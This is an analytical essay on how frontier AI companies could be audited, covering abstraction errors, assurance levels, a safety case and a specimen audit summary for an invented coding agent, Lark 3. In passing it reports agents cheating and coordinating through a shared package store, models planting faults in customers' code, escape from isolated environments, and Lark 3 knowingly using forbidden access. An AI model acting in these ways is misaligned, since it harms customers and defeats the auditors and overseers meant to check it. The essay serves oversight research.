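
- deliberate misuse of an AI system, such as for a cyberattack
- unintended behavior, when a system pursues the wrong goal or performs unreliably
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI

This is a much better starting point than the accord because information security has its own category. But the second category combines alignment with ordinary unreliability, and alignment needs a separate finding. The combined category would include both a model that writes faulty code through lack of skill and one that plants faults on purpose. If an auditor tested accuracy for two months and motives for two days, a favorable finding on "unintended behavior" would mostly be about accuracy.

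Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because they worry about what they call abstraction errors, which means judging a whole system by one part or a simplified version of it. They think risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, so a sound test of one component can still support a wrong conclusion about the company.

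An evaluator might test a model that can only answer questions, and the company might then give it an email account and permission to run programs. An auditor might examine every product on sale but miss a research model that the company uses only internally, like the one most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were running. Governance can also undo a good technical result if a safety team has the written power to stop a release but executives routinely overrule it.

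Abstraction errors resemble scope errors but need a different remedy. A reader who takes tests of one chatbot as proof that the whole company is safe makes an abstraction error, and a wider audit would help. It is a scope error to take the company's security audit as proof that the chatbot is aligned. An auditor could extend that audit to every office and data center without learning anything about the chatbot's goals.

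### What an AI Assurance Level measures

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit gives.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
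| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and checks more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Like other levels of assurance, an AAL measures confidence in an audit's findings, so a high AAL can accompany a serious problem. Suppose an AAL-1 audit of one company finds no serious problems, while an AAL-2 audit of its competitor finds that the competitor's model sabotages customers' code. If a purchasing form recorded only each supplier's AAL, the competitor would rank first despite the worse finding.

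The name makes this mistake more likely, since "AI Assurance Level 2" (AAL-2) sounds like a grade for the AI. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, conclusions and reasoning as well as its level. That would let people who read the report tell the difference, but it wouldn't help someone who only saw "AAL-2 audited" on a website.

A more serious mistake would be for a buyer to assume that "no significant deception" at AAL-4 includes deception by the model. Brundage and colleagues define AAL-4 by what the auditor can rule out about the company being audited. A company could be completely honest with its auditor and still have a model that deceives them both, though an AAL-4 auditor would presumably study the model closely as well.

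A single level for the whole audit can also hide differences between findings. An auditor who had six months of complete security logs but only a week with the model would be confident about security and unsure about alignment, and one level could not express both. Stating the level of confidence beside each finding would solve this with almost no extra work.

### One audit or several?

The best argument for auditing the whole company is that security and alignment problems can make each other worse. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each in its own closed-off environment. A security auditor finds that 5 percent of the environments have a gap, and an alignment evaluator finds that 2 percent of the agents would misuse a gap if they found one. If the two problems occur independently, about 10 agents will be in an environment with a gap they would use to escape.

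But if the agents can also send each other messages, an agent that gets out can fetch things for those that can't, and all 200 willing agents could take part in an attack. Each specialist would have reported a correct percentage, and neither would have had a reason to multiply the two or ask whether the agents could exchange messages. The agents at OpenAI similarly used a shared package store to organize, so their willingness to cheat and the weak isolation were more dangerous together than either would have been alone.

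With separate reports, a good result on one property cannot make up for a bad result on another. If an auditor scores a company 90 out of 100 for information security, 90 for misuse and 30 for alignment, the average is 70, which might count as a pass. The auditor could publish the lowest score instead, which would be more cautious, but a customer who only needed to know about data protection would learn nothing about it from the 30.

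Separate findings also suit auditors' expertise. Desai writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Desai adds that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors where one firm lacks the skills. They also suggest an accreditation program with endorsements for specialties. A firm endorsed only for information security might then have to bring in someone else for alignment.

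The two approaches are compatible if one team investigates the whole company and the specialists sign separate findings. The auditors would have to learn how the company works only once, as in the earlier example of a combined audit. They would need to add a finding on how the problems interact, since no single specialist is responsible for that. They should also decline to give an overall verdict, even though this might disappoint a company that is paying for one.

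### Linking the findings with a safety case

If the findings are separate, someone still has to work out what they mean together. One way to do this is to write a safety case, as the developers of the pedestrian-detection system did. A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use of a system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It also states the assumptions the argument depends on.

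A hypothetical company, Larkmoor, sells a coding agent called Lark 3. Larkmoor claims that customers can let Lark 3 edit their software with an acceptably low risk of deliberately planted errors. Its safety case might rest on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are using the same model that the auditor tested | Access logs, and a check that the weights have not changed | Information security |
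| An outsider cannot easily get the model to plant errors | Attacks by hired testers | Misuse |
| The model does not plant errors of its own accord | Behavioral tests and a review of its training | Alignment |
| Reviewers catch most planted errors before they do harm | A trial with errors that testers inserted | Containment |

A reader can test the argument by removing one piece of evidence and seeing which conclusions no longer follow. Without the access logs, nobody knows whether the behavioral tests describe the model customers use. The logs cannot replace the behavioral tests, however, because the two support different claims.

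Some arithmetic shows why Larkmoor needs the last claim. Suppose the auditor tests Lark 3 on 3,000 coding tasks and finds no planted errors. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would plant none in 3,000 tasks only about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If customers give Lark 3 two million tasks a month, a rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 2,000 planted errors a month. If reviewers caught 95 percent, about 100 would get through.

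These figures depend on assumptions that the safety case should state. The test tasks have to resemble real work, and the model must not behave better because it recognizes a test. The reviewers' success rate is based on errors that testers inserted, and a capable model might hide its own errors more carefully.

A safety case can also be persuasive without being right. The company usually writes it, and may leave out threats it has not thought of or would rather not discuss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a similar structure but did not satisfy METR's reviewers on misalignment, though the structure helped them explain which parts they accepted and why. Purchasing departments are unlikely to read a document that long, so most buyers will need a summary.

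### A specimen summary

The following is a one-page public summary of an audit of Larkmoor. The company, the auditor and all the results are invented.

> Larkmoor AI: external audit of the Lark 3 coding agent, February 1 to March 31, 2027
>
> The auditor gives no overall verdict. Each finding applies only to its own row.

| Subject | Finding | Evidence | Confidence | Not examined | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
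| Information security | Favorable. Controls on access to the model weights worked, except for two late reviews | Six months of access logs; an attempted break-in by hired testers | High | Data centers run by suppliers; what the model does with its own access | After 12 months, a break-in, or a move to new data centers |
| Misuse | Mixed. The model refused 480 of 500 requests for help with serious cyberattacks | Requests written by the auditor | Moderate | Biological and chemical threats; versions without the usual filters | After 6 months, a change to the model or its filters, or news of a way around them |
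| Alignment | Unfavorable. The model planted no errors in 3,000 coding tasks, but knowingly used forbidden access in 21 | The tasks, the model's written reasoning, and training records | High that the problem exists; low on how often it occurs in real use | Behavior when the model sees no sign of a test; agents used only inside Larkmoor | After 3 months, any further training, or access to new tools |

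> Interactions: The late access reviews could give the model more time to use forbidden access before anyone noticed. The auditor did not test this.
>
> Independence: Larkmoor paid for the audit. The auditor did not help design the controls.
>
> Quotation: Larkmoor may quote a finding only with the rest of its row.

The alignment row shows why confidence needs its own column. The auditor is highly confident of a bad finding there, because the model's written reasoning includes the fact that the access was forbidden. A badge reading only "high confidence" would make Larkmoor's worst result look like a good one.

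The expiry conditions follow a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An expiry date alone would not be enough, since a company might retrain its model the week after an audit.

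Separate rows make expiry easier to handle. If Larkmoor trains Lark 3 further in May, the findings on misuse and alignment lapse immediately, but the finding on information security can remain valid because the access controls are the same. With a single verdict, Larkmoor would have to repeat the whole audit or keep advertising a result that was partly out of date.

### Would the summary prevent overreading?

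The summary helps most when buyers lack information. In Schwartz and Woloshin's drug trial, many people made better choices after reading a short explanation of what approval did not establish. The "Not examined" column gives buyers the same kind of help where they already look for the result.

The summary is less certain to prevent a halo effect like the one Houston and Taylor's results suggest. A buyer might take the bad alignment finding less seriously because Larkmoor's security is good. The risk is probably greater when an alignment row contains only "not examined", because the buyer then has no bad finding to weigh against the good one. Three detailed rows could also look more impressive than one.

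The rule on quotation limits what Larkmoor can say about the findings, but the company could still truthfully call itself "independently audited". The auditor could forbid that phrase in its contract if it is willing to risk losing the client. Larkmoor might also hide the summary deep in its website and put the auditor's logo on the front page.

The summary would not help a hospital whose form only asks, yes or no, whether the supplier has had "an external AI audit". The analyst would correctly enter "yes" for Larkmoor, and nobody else would see the alignment row. Auditors could make this less likely by issuing the findings as three documents with different names, as the AICPA did when it separated SOC 1 from SOC 2. The hospital would then have to decide which of the three it wanted.

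Buyers who mainly want protection from blame would find the summary inconvenient. After an incident, an employee who bought Lark 3 could hardly say that the audit had been reassuring, since the one-page summary reported misconduct. But such buyers could avoid this problem by choosing a supplier that publishes less. Companies with poor alignment findings would then have a reason to publish only their security row, and careful companies that published everything would look worse than their competitors.

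The six companies could prevent this by agreeing to each publish every row, including the empty ones. They have promised under the accord to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could make this agreement at one of those meetings. They could also write their January standards separately for each property, so that every auditor has definite criteria for judging alignment.

Full disclosure has risks. A list of the systems that a security auditor skipped could show a thief where to look, and a developer that knows exactly how an auditor tests alignment can train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. In the public version, the auditor could describe the type of system it did not examine without naming the system. It should not omit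 the gap entirely, because readers would then assume the auditor examined everything.

Nobody has tested this format on buyers. A researcher could give two groups of purchasing staff versions of the summary that differ only in the security row, which would be favorable for one group and unfavorable for the other. The alignment row would read "not examined" in both, and the researcher would ask each group how likely the model is to plant errors in a customer's code. A difference of a few percentage points between the groups' average estimates might be reasonable, since good security can be weak evidence of a careful company. A difference of 20 points would mean buyers were still reading the security finding as a finding about alignment, despite the warning printed above it.
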